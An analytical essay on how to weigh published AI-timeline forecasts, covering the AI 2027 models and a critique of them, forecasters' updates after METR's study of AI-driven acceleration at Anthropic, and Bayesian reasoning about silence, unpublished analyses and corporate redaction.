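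The most valuable thing to find in a rationale is a disagreement about what a measurement means. Survey respondents who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who gave later dates, so the two groups partly disagreed about the pace of progress. But Epoch AI points out that a person can also give a late date because they think benchmark scores are weak evidence of how close AGI is. It sees this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031 at the time, while Erdil has argued publicly that AGI is decades away.

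A record benchmark score should therefore change Lifland's forecast more than Erdil's, and Erdil's late date is no reason to expect low scores. More benchmark results would hardly help an onlooker choose between them. It would be more useful to look for evidence of whether AI that does well on tests also does well at real work, such as companies' records of how their own staff use it.

### Taking a published model apart

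Readers can learn the most about an expert's reasoning from a model with stated parameters, because they can change the inputs and run it again. The best-known example in AI forecasting accompanied *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent in 2027. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published the calculations behind the scenario's dates. Some of these predict when there will be a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human.

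*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) is by a computational physicist who went through the code and was unimpressed. It explains that one of AI 2027's two methods starts with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025, projects how it will grow, and predicts a superhuman coder once the horizon is long enough. Lifland thought that would take a horizon of ten years, while a fellow forecaster thought 1.5 months would do. The model then adds a few months for the system to become cheap, and shortens the whole path to account for AI speeding up the research.

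The forecasters divided most of their probability about equally between two curves. On the exponential curve, the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. On the superexponential one, the first doubling also takes 4.5 months, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. However many doublings there are, their total length never exceeds

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

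The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. The following table shows how long each curve takes to reach Lifland's ten years, counted as 20,000 working hours and leaving out the model's later adjustments:

| Starting time horizon | Exponential | Superexponential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

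An AI that starts out 60 billion times worse reaches the target 13 years later on the exponential curve, but only eight months later on the superexponential one. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation with the 15-nanosecond figure, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035.

You can use the same test on any published model. If you change the data drastically and the answer barely moves, the answer comes from the assumed curve. titotal accepts that such a curve could be a fair approximation over a few years, but then the forecasters need good reasons for choosing it. One of their reasons was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal replied that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, which supports a slower curve. Another reason was that METR had measured faster growth in 2024 and 2025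 than before. But this finding rested on few data points and could equally reflect a one-off boost or a move to a faster exponential.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He disagreed about method but accepted some of the objections, agreed to drop the argument about release dates and promised other corrections. His revised model also treated the 10% as uncertain, whereas the original had fixed it. titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

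Later data fall between the two curves. METR's doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026 is shorter than the exponential curve's 4.5 months, but the superexponential curve would have reached about 2.5 months by then. This isn't a clean test, because METR's figure is for 50% success on a harder set of tasks. The scenario as a whole was also somewhat too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated that progress on its quantitative predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%.

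None of this shows that a date in the late 2020s was unreasonable. titotal's critique is a reason to treat the model's output as its authors' judgement, with no extra weight because a simulation produced it. It would be unfair to trust these authors less than people who published only a date, since nobody can find the mistakes in a private calculation.

### What a change of mind shows

When someone changes a forecast, you can calculate how strong they think the new evidence is. If a forecaster moves from 20% to 60% after reading a report, their odds go from 1/4 to 3/2, so they treated the report as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6. If you haven't read it but trust their reading, you can multiply your own odds by 6, even if you thought their 20% was much too high. If you started at 5%, you would move to 24%.

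It is even better if the person names the belief that turned out to be wrong. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) contains a good example. Its author had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be around 20 times as long. The author adds that the time horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies seems to be two or three times shorter than on METR's. Readers can check whether they had also assumed a gap of only four, and those who hadn't have no such mistake to correct.

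The largest recent change of mind was at the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote on 10 November 2026 that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

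Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project say the biggest single reason for their update was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, which by their calculation means AI sped up progress 1.7 times. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. But METR would not have been surprised if the overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it were 1.3, the part due to AI would be a little over 1.2, which would be much less surprising. A reader who thinks METR's estimate is too high should therefore update much less than the AI Futures Project did.

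Working backwards shows what else the new forecast depends on. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. Such an AI would also be a superhuman AI researcher, so it can't arrive before the first superhuman AI researcher does. Suppose one author gives the superhuman researcher a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and the broader system a 50% chance. That author must think that, if the researcher arrives by then, there is a 71% chance that the broader system will too. A reader might accept the forecast for the researcher and still doubt that AI could go from doing research to doing everything within months.

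Zvi thinks the change was in the right direction, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He complains that many people were only catching up, since AI companies had been describing their faster internal progress for months. If that is right, the date of an announcement can be misleading. Anyone who took the companies' statements seriously in the summer has already made part of the update, and shouldn't repeat that part because someone else has now made it.

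### Several forecasts from one source

The AI Futures Project wasn't the only forecaster to change its predictions. Zvi reports that Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, also made new and much more alarming predictions in response to METR's report. The forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, covered the wave of shorter forecasts two weeks after METR's report came out. METR, the AI Futures Project, Christiano and Sentinel may not be four independent sources, since at least Christiano was responding to METR's report.

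Suppose you give a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 a 10% chance, and you assign METR's report a likelihood ratio of 6. Counting the report once raises your estimate to 40%. If you treated the other three reactions as separate evidence of the same strength, you would multiply your odds by 6 four times and reach 99%. The reactions still provide some evidence, because capable people read the report closely and found it convincing. Giving each of them a weight of one tenth would take you to 53%.

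Readers can avoid counting a source twice by tracing each forecast back to the measurements behind it. METR's estimate rests on Anthropic's internal data. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a chart of test scores for every model the company has built, including three better than any it had released. The trend becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) Lifland and colleagues use several methods, but two of them depend on Anthropic's figures, so their conclusion has less independent support than it appears to. One method keeps only the runs of their older model that match METR's estimate, and the other extends a graph Anthropic published of how much of its research AI has automated. If Anthropic's figures are unusual or misleading, both methods will be wrong in the same direction.

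Sentinel's date needs the same check. The timing suggests that its forecasters may also have been reacting to METR's report, but doesn't prove it. Until a reader finds that Sentinel had a reason that didn't come from Anthropic, it is more cautious to give its move very little extra weight.

METR's data also influenced some earlier changes of mind. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The first reason listed was a new version of METR's time-horizon data. Naam points out that several other famous charts predicting a fast take-off use the same data, including the one behind AI 2027. A reader who has studied METR's chart has already seen much of the evidence for all these forecasts.

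By the same reasoning, Naam's evidence of slower progress on real work at OpenAI and Google deserves more weight than the opinion of a fifth or sixth forecaster who has read METR's report, because the evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic's data. It doesn't refute METR's estimate, which concerns well-specified tasks at a different company.

### Where published reasons mislead

People don't always know why they believe what they do. One commenter on the *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) compared their own dates with those of Lifland and Kokotajlo. After looking at the numbers more closely, the commenter withdrew the comparison, moved towards slightly later dates, and admitted that their views weren't very stable on reflection. Most forecasters probably have this problem, though few say so. Even a published model may leave out the decisive step. As titotal notes, AI 2027's "all things considered"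 forecast adjusted the model's results for politics and the economy without explaining how.

You can sometimes tell whether an expert's stated reason is the real one by checking whether their forecast changes when the reason no longer holds. If an author gives up an argument but keeps the same forecast date, the argument probably wasn't what supported the date. Similarly, someone who says that benchmarks convinced them should become less confident when benchmark progress slows. If they don't, readers shouldn't count benchmarks as the evidence behind that person's forecast.

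The other problem is that confident and striking views are more likely to reach an audience. Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within weeks. Many of them must have concluded that its authors expected superintelligence in 2027, but that was their most likely year, and their medians were later. The authors added a note in November 2025 to prevent this misunderstanding. Their update a year later again has a 2027 intelligence explosion in its title, but in the text they give a range of probabilities and warn that they wrote it quickly and may have made modelling mistakes.

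Press coverage further filters what experts say. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) opens with some of the most alarmed statements of the previous weeks, then explains that even in that community, most people expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. It also describes the community as a small world where, for example, Christiano and METR's Ajeya Cotra are married. People who know each other this well have often heard each other's arguments before they publish.

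A researcher who read METR's report and moved their forecast from 2032 to 2031 is unlikely to write a post about it. If a hundred experts read the report and five changed their forecasts sharply, the public may hear only from those five. Panels such as LEAP have less of this problem because they survey the same people repeatedly, including those who haven't changed their minds.

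## When a missing analysis is evidence

Sometimes nobody seems to have published the analysis that readers would expect to find. Someone who expects AI progress to continue may reason that if there were a strong argument for an imminent slowdown, they would have read it by now. Someone who expects a slowdown may reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Who is right depends on how likely they were to come across such an argument if it existed, and on what they would have seen if it didn't.

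### The likelihood ratio of silence

Silence counts against a claim to the degree that publication would have been likelier if the claim were true. It works like the missing invitation in the example about an AI company's new model:

likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − chance of publication if the claim is true) ÷ (1 − chance of publication if the claim is false)

Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a strong argument for an imminent slowdown in AI exists, published or not. If it exists, you think there is a 60% chance that you would have seen it by now. If it doesn't, you think there is a 20% chance that you would have seen a weak argument and mistaken it for a strong one. You have seen neither. The chance of that was 40% if the strong argument exists and 80% if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is one half. Your odds fall from 3:7 to 3:14, and your credence falls from 30% to about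 18%.

This result depends heavily on the 60% figure. If a strong argument would have reached you only 25% of the time, the ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.94, and your credence falls only to about 29%.

Silence can also be evidence for the claim. Suppose that anyone who has a strong argument suppresses it and discourages colleagues from discussing the subject, so that you would see any argument at all only 10% of the time. When there is no strong argument to hide, people speculate freely, and you would see a lookalike 30% of the time. Silence then has a probability of 90% in the first case and 70% in the second, a ratio of about 1.3, which raises your credence from 30% to about 36%. Secrecy alone doesn't have this effect. If companies hid every strong argument but lookalikes appeared 20% of the time either way, the ratio would be 1 and your credence would stay at 30%. To treat silence as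 a sign of a cover-up, you need a reason to think that publication is less likely when the claim is true than when it is false.

In the first version of the example, seeing an apparently strong argument would have raised your credence from 30% to 56%, so not seeing one must lower it. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls this the risk principle: an experiment that could support a hypothesis must also be able to count against it. The two changes can differ greatly in size, though. When an argument is unlikely to be published even if the claim is true, seeing one may raise your credence a lot, while not seeing one hardly lowers it.

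People have published arguments for slower progress, such as Naam's about the gap between test scores and real work. A reader who finds one of them strong has no missing analysis to treat as evidence.

### Whether you would have heard

The 60% is an estimate of coverage, the degree to which a person's sources would have reported a thing if it were so. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied when coverage is good enough for a person to know something just from not having heard otherwise. Palermos (2015), in *Spreading the Credit*, gives the example of someone who watched last night's sports news and therefore knows that Lionel Messi hasn't signed for Real Madrid. Goldberg thinks that five conditions are together sufficient for such knowledge:

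- Some people in the community make a habit of reporting on that sort of matter.
- They are reliable at finding out the truth about it and making it public.
- They have had enough time to do so.
- The person hasn't come across a report.
- The person would have come across one if it existed.

A slowdown that had already shown up in AI's time horizons would nearly meet these conditions. METR measures new models and publishes the results, and people who follow AI usually hear about them quickly. They are much less likely to hear an argument that a slowdown is about to start. The best evidence for it might be a training run that failed inside a company last month, which few people know about and none of them has had time to write up, even if they were free to.

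People often overestimate how much of the relevant news reaches them. In an article for the Illinois Times, Goldberg recalls telling a friend that extreme poverty had fallen a great deal over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, because he thought he would have heard. But the fall had received little news coverage, so the fact that he hadn't heard of it was almost no evidence against it. Goldberg also warns about news sources that cover only one side's stories. Someone who reads only writers who expect fast AI progress may have the same problem, if those writers seldom pass on arguments for a slowdown.

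Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, merge Goldberg's first three conditions into one. They require a source that tracks whether a claim is true and makes the evidence available in time. This also covers sources, such as eyesight, that don't report anything in the ordinary sense. When coverage is good, a person will have evidence for most true claims of the relevant kind and for few false ones. If they then lack good enough evidence to believe such a claim, that gives them good enough evidence to believe it is false.

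They also agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that evidence has to spread beyond whoever first finds it. A local reporter's discovery doesn't help a distant reader unless a news agency passes it on. A result that circulates only on a company's internal message board likewise gives the public no coverage, however many employees have read it.

The slowdown example falls well short of this standard. If a strong argument would have reached you 95% of the time and a lookalike only 5% of the time, silence would have taken you from 30% to about 2%. With the original figures, you are still at 18%, too high to dismiss the possibility. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, notes that relying on coverage keeps discussion to a minimum and can justify dismissing surprising claims. That saves time when someone says the Eiffel Tower has collapsed, but it is risky when the claim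 is about unpublished research.

### The historian's argument from silence

Historians have the same problem when a chronicle doesn't mention an event. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) lists conditions for inferring that the event didn't happen, which John Lange gathered in 1966 from textbooks on historical method. There must be a surviving document that doesn't mention the event, and its author must have meant to list every event of that kind and been unable to overlook this one. Lange still thought such arguments could only be suggestive, and wanted a historian and a specialist in probability to work out together how strong they are.

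Few publications about AI meet Lange's second condition. Newsletter writers cover whatever interests them, so a missing topic means little. An obstacle's absence from a review meant to list every serious obstacle to further progress would be stronger evidence than its absence from a dozen newsletters.

Duncan's other example is the Sherlock Holmes story in which a guard dog doesn't bark on the night someone steals a racehorse. Holmes infers that the dog knew the thief. But Holmes wasn't there that night, and he assumes the dog was silent because no witness mentioned a bark. The dog might have been asleep or drugged, or it might have barked without the witnesses noticing. Duncan thinks people accept the inference largely because of Holmes's authority, since nobody can supply real numbers for such cases.

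The philosopher Timothy McGrew later suggested a way to estimate them, which Milstead explains in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*. McGrew multiplies three chances, which are that the author would have noticed the event, that they would have recorded it if they noticed, and that the record would have survived. The product is a rough minimum for the chance that we would have evidence of the event if it had happened. Suppose you think the event is as likely to have happened as not, and that there would be no record if it didn't. If each of the three chances is 90%, silence raises your credence that it didn't happen from 50% to 79%. If each is 67%, it rises only to 59%.

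The same method shows how the figures in the slowdown example might arise. Someone has to notice the argument, write it up and publish it where you will see it. If each step has an 84% chance, the chance of all three is about 60%. If each has a 63% chance, it is only about 25%, and you learn almost nothing from the silence even though each step is more likely than not. People who estimate the overall chance by intuition will probably set it too high, because it is easy to think about whether an expert would have noticed something and forget the later steps.

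More steps weaken the argument from silence further. Milstead discusses Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity, who argued that the early bishop Papias didn't know the Gospels of Luke and John because the later historian Eusebius, who had read Papias, never says that he mentioned them. Papias and Eusebius would each have had to notice, record and pass on the information, which makes six steps. If each step has a 95% chance, silence raises a 50% credence to 79%, but if each has a 60% chance, it raises it to only 51%. Someone who learns about AI research from a newsletter has the same problem, because an argument reaches them only if both the researcher and the newsletter's author thought it worth writing about.

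### From a missing argument to the forecast

Learning that a strong argument for a slowdown probably doesn't exist is not the same as learning that there will be no slowdown. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that having found no good argument for a claim can lower the probability of the claim itself. Their proof requires four assumptions:

- You are unsure how many good arguments for the claim exist.
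- The more there are, the more probable the claim is.
- The more there are, the less likely you are to have found none.
- Once you know how many there are, whether you have found one tells you nothing further about the claim.

Having found none makes it more likely that there are few or none to find, and the claim is less probable in that case. Suppose you would give a slowdown a 60% chance if a strong argument for it exists and a 20% chance if none does. Before you notice the silence, your forecast is

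0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 20% = 32%

Afterwards, the chance that a strong argument exists is 17.6%, and the forecast is

0.176 × 60% + 0.824 × 20% ≈ 27%

The missing analysis nearly halved the probability that a strong argument for a slowdown exists, but it lowered the forecast probability of a slowdown by only five percentage points, because a slowdown can happen even if nobody had a good argument for it beforehand.

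Eva and Hartmann adapted their proof from *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014), which considers scientists who try hard to find a rival to a theory and fail. Under similar assumptions, their failure supports the theory, and how much depends on who has been searching and for how long. *Realism and the absence of rivals* (Dellsén, 2017) makes the related point that the chance of a rival theory fitting the evidence equally well depends on how scientists organise their work and how much time has passed. A thousand researchers' failure to find an argument in five years is better evidence than ten researchers' failure in a month, particularly if the thousand don't all work on the same idea.

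The third assumption fails if people suppress strong arguments so thoroughly that you would see fewer of them when they exist, as in the example where silence raised your credence to 36%. The fourth fails if a slowdown would itself make companies more secretive, because silence would then be a sign of a slowdown even if you already knew how many arguments there were.

One objection is that the reasoning works equally well in reverse. If you have also found no good argument that progress will continue, you could conclude that a slowdown is coming. In the example, finding no good argument for a slowdown multiplies the odds of a slowdown by 0.79. If finding no good argument for continued progress multiplied them by 1.27, the two would cancel and you would be back at 32%.

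Eva and Hartmann agree that anyone who checks only one side for missing arguments is ignoring relevant evidence. They make an exception for claims where only one side could be expected to produce arguments. They borrow it from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, who thought the case against green goblins is simply that there is no good reason to believe in them. The exception doesn't fit AI forecasts, because there would be trends and mechanisms to point to whether progress slows or continues. A forecaster therefore has to ask what is missing on both sides. People have published detailed models of fast progress, such as the one behind AI 2027, so on that side the reader mostly has to judge arguments that exist.

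### Nobody looked, or nobody told you

A reader who finds nothing often can't tell whether there was nothing to find, nobody looked, or someone found something and didn't share it. Strevens imagines sending an expedition to look for a fossil that would link two species. If the expedition finishes its dig and finds nothing, that is some evidence that the linking form never existed. If it hasn't reported back, or its truck broke down on the way, you have learned nothing about the fossil.

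Suppose that in the slowdown example there is a 70% chance that anyone has looked properly for a strong argument. A proper search would find an existing argument 90% of the time, and people publish 95% of the strong arguments they find. Multiplying these gives the original 60%. Suppose also that lookalikes come only from people who looked, and still appear in 20% of cases where there is no strong argument. Out of 1,000 such cases, 680 end in silence:

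| Why you have seen nothing | A strong argument exists | None exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody looked | 90 | 210 |
| Someone looked and found nothing | 21 | 350 |
| Someone found it and didn't publish | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 560 |

Given only the silence, the chance that a strong argument exists is 120 in 680, the same 18% as before. If you then learn that nobody has looked, the chance is 90 in 300, your original 30%. If you learn instead that someone has looked, it is 30 in 380, or 8%. So asking a researcher whether anyone has tried is an easy way to improve the forecast. A published statement that someone looked and found nothing is even better, because you can check how they looked.

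This inference works only if people usually publish what they find. If they published half of their strong arguments instead of 95%, learning that someone had looked would leave you with a 25% chance that a strong argument exists, because many of the searches that led to no publication would have found one.

Archaeologists often rely on failed searches as evidence, and *Inference from absence* (Wallach, 2019) explains why they can. People who live in one place for a generation leave a lot of pottery and stone behind, and a careful excavation has a good chance of finding some. Suppose a dig would find such traces 80% of the time if people had lived there, and 10% of the time if nobody had, because stray objects from the period ended up at the site. Finding nothing is then 4.5 times as likely if the site was uninhabited. If a search would find existing traces only 10% of the time, as may happen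 with rare fossils, finding nothing is only 1.1 times as likely when there are none to find.

A failed search is also weak evidence about places nobody searched. Archaeologists long found no trace of people in the Americas from before about 13,500 years ago, and many concluded that nobody had arrived earlier. Wallach notes that discoveries elsewhere have since strongly challenged this view. Similarly, someone who has searched English-language papers and blogs for an argument about AI hasn't searched Chinese companies' technical reports or anyone's internal memos.

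Brewer (2024), in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that absence is evidence when researchers had strongly expected to find something. Scientists who study the distant past seldom have such expectations, but they still draw conclusions from what they don't find. The likelihood ratio, however, requires only that finding something was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, and weak silences can add up. Ten independent silences with a ratio of 0.94 each multiply to about one half, the same as the single silence in the main example. The silences of ten newsletters can't be multiplied this way if their writers all follow the same few researchers, because they aren't independent.

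Strevens's objection is harder to answer. Scientists may agree that a failed search counts against a fossil's existence but disagree about how much, because the chance of finding the fossil depends on guesses about where the animal lived and how well its bones would have survived. The chance that someone would have published an argument about AI is also a guess, so a forecaster can try several plausible values. Here, lowering that chance from 60% to 25% raises the result from 18% to 29%, and a forecaster who finds a range that wide should not rely much on the absence of a published argument.

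### Silence from someone who wants to persuade

Silence can be much more informative when a person has been asked a direct question. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, model a speaker who wants the audience to believe a claim but also has a reason to be accurate. If the speaker thinks the claim is true, they say so. If they think it is false, they lie when the penalty for lying is small and say nothing when it is large. They also say nothing if they don't know whether the claim is true and accuracy matters.

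Suppose a journalist asks the head of an AI company whether its next model is a big improvement. The executive wants investors to think so, but could face a lawsuit for a false statement. You start with a 50% credence that the model is a big improvement and an 80% credence that the executive knows whether it is. If it is, the executive stays silent only if they don't know, which is 20% of the time. If it isn't, they always stay silent. The likelihood ratio is 0.2, so silence lowers your credence in a big improvement to 17%. If there were only a 40% chance that the executive knew, your credence would fall only to 38%, because ignorance would be a more plausible explanation for the silence.

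People seem to reason roughly like this. In one experiment by Young and colleagues, 325 people read dialogues about a politician who ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. They took the silence as a bad sign when the politician would have liked to say yes, and more so when the politician was the finance minister or was speaking in parliament, where lying was illegal. The model's predictions explained 98% of the variation in the average answers across the eight dialogues. The experiment shows how people interpret silence, but it doesn't show that they interpret it correctly.

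A second experiment fitted the model less well. In it, an employee wouldn't say whether a colleague had broken the rules at work. When the two were friends, participants took the silence as a sign of guilt, as the model predicts. When they were enemies, participants took it as a sign of innocence, but they gave it more weight if the employee knew little or was at a party than if the employee was well informed or at an official enquiry. The model predicts the reverse. Young and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected employees to protect one another out of loyalty, but they haven't found a version of the model that reproduces the result.

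Loyalty isn't the only reason for silence that is unrelated to whether a claim is true. A company that never discusses unreleased models will refuse to answer questions about its next one however good it is, so the refusal has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Commercial secrecy can also stop researchers from publishing, whatever they found. Before drawing a conclusion from silence, an onlooker should check whether the same person has answered similar questions when the answer was welcome.

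Under the model, silence in the slowdown example should be stronger evidence when it comes from a well-informed sceptic who has predicted a slowdown for years and cares about being accurate. Such a person would be eager to publish a strong argument for a slowdown, so if they have seen the latest results and still offer nothing new, they probably don't have one. Silence from a busy researcher with no public position is much weaker evidence, since they might have the argument and never write it down.

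## Why analyses of AI progress go unpublished

In the slowdown example, the likelihood ratio of silence depended mostly on a guess that a strong argument, if it existed, would have had a 60% chance of reaching you. A few companies and their staff hold much of the best evidence about AI progress, so the real chance depends on what they would gain or lose by sharing it.

### When silence implies bad news

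If sellers know how good their product is and can prove it at no cost, buyers should assume the worst of a seller who says nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both reached this conclusion in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose every AI company has run a test that scores its model from 1 to 5. All five scores are equally common, and investors know that every company has a score. If nobody published, investors would assume the average, 3, so companies with a 4 or a 5 would publish to show that they are better. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so companies with a 3 would publish too. The remaining scores, 1 and 2, average 1.5, so companies with a 2 would also publish. Only companies with a 1 would have no reason to publish, and investors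 could work out their score from their silence.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye considered an audience that can't tell whether the information exists. Suppose five of ten companies never ran the test, and the other five scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The companies that scored 1 and 2 can stay silent and pass for untested ones, whose models average 3. The seven silent companies then average (5 × 3 + 1 + 2) ÷ 7, or about 2.6, so investors should think only slightly less of a silent company than of a typical one. If only one company in ten had skipped the test, that average would be 1.7.

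The inference also weakens if publishing helps a company's rivals. Suppose publishing a 5 would show rivals how to match it, so companies with a 5 always keep quiet. If every company has run the test, those with a 1 or a 2 now stay silent too, because investors can't distinguish them from the companies with a 5. The silent companies then have scores of 1, 2 and 5, and their average of 2.7 is a poor estimate of any one company's score. AI companies often have this reason to keep quiet, so their silence is harder to interpret than an ordinary seller's.

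People also tend to be too trusting when silence is bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The second player earned more for a closer guess, and the first earned more for a higher one. The second player knew that the first always had a number, so in theory they should have guessed 1 after a silence. The first players revealed high numbers and often withheld low ones, but the second players' guesses after a silence were too high on average. The first players predicted those guesses fairly accurately, so they had good reason to withhold low numbers.

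The guessers weren't sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. People who follow AI rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what a company left unsaid. So they are likely to make the same mistake when a company wants to impress them and could easily have published a good result.

### What keeps people quiet

Companies and researchers have several reasons to keep an analysis of AI progress to themselves, and these reasons bias an onlooker in different directions:

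| Reason for silence | What it mostly hides | Likely error by an onlooker who overlooks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trade secrecy | Methods that work, unreleased models | Expecting too little progress |
| Fear of speeding up rivals | What is driving progress | Expecting too little progress |
| Wish to impress investors | Disappointing results | Expecting too much progress |
| Confidentiality terms | Good and bad results alike | Could go either way |
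| Lack of time or reward | Checks that found nothing new | Expecting too much change |
| Fear of looking foolish | Forecasts far from the usual ones | Thinking that experts agree more than they do |

In 2026, trade secrecy hid evidence that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Someone who looked only at its public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a single jump with Mythos, but Zvi points out that this argument fails once you include the unreleased models. Anthropic had previously reported progress at about 1.7 times the old pace, and the estimate rose to 1.9 when METR included newer internal models.

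But secrecy can also hide evidence against rapid self-improvement. When Anthropic assessed Mythos earlier in the year, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than to help from AI. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people who had made the advances, but it said this was also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. Outsiders who suspected that AI was already building better AI therefore lacked some of the best evidence against that view.

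Lack of time usually keeps uneventful results from being published, since few people write up a check that turned out as expected, but it can also leave progress unreported. In the AI Digest survey, the final score on the machine-learning test RE-Bench came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the test's seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might well have scored higher if someone had evaluated them, so the published record may have been too low even though nobody was hiding anything.

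### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is unusual because outsiders saw the unpublished evidence and could say how it affected their views. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff had test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

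METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, from which the company could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. The findings did depend on it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

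Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two reasons for the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are plausible, but readers can't infer from them what was in the missing pages, because even a list of failed experiments would save rivals time.

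METR's conclusions are more helpful. The main public evidence for its estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed was Anthropic's index of test scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The philosopher Toby Ord objected that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If you allow for that, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Rodriguez thinks this is a fair point about the scores, but relays a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris that they weren't METR's main reason, just the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. METR said that the redacted evidence had made it take the doubling more seriously.

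If METR read the evidence correctly, the unpublished part pointed towards faster progress, and someone who judged only by what was public would have underestimated it. Suppose the test scores leave you evenly divided between a speed-up of about 1.4 and one of about 2, and METR, which has also seen the redacted evidence, favours 2. If you think METR would do so 75% of the time when the true figure is 2 and 25% when it is 1.4, your credence in 2 should rise from 50% to 75%. It shouldn't rise further just because Anthropic redacted so much, since METR's conclusion already takes the redacted evidence into account.

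How much to trust METR here is debatable. It said that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the data. But it does evaluate Anthropic's claims critically. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that the staff survey the company relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. In November, it also gave very little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's employees reported working up to 12 times faster.

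Anthropic's next risk report, in August, shows that a vague statement can work much like silence. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, so a high figure was bad news here. Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Anthropic's statement was consistent with that figure, but a reader could easily have imagined something like 1.3. By Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, a company that could have shown 1.3 would have gained by saying so, so a sceptical reader should have guessed a number close to 2. That inference isn't certain, because the company may have doubted its own measurements. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,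 research group says*.

The redactions also matter to anyone looking for signs of a slowdown, because Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still say that it had seen no evidence of a significant shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms in the next 12 months. It added that it wasn't confident and that its view had changed several times as it learned more. This statement is better evidence than public silence, but readers can't check how thoroughly METR looked.

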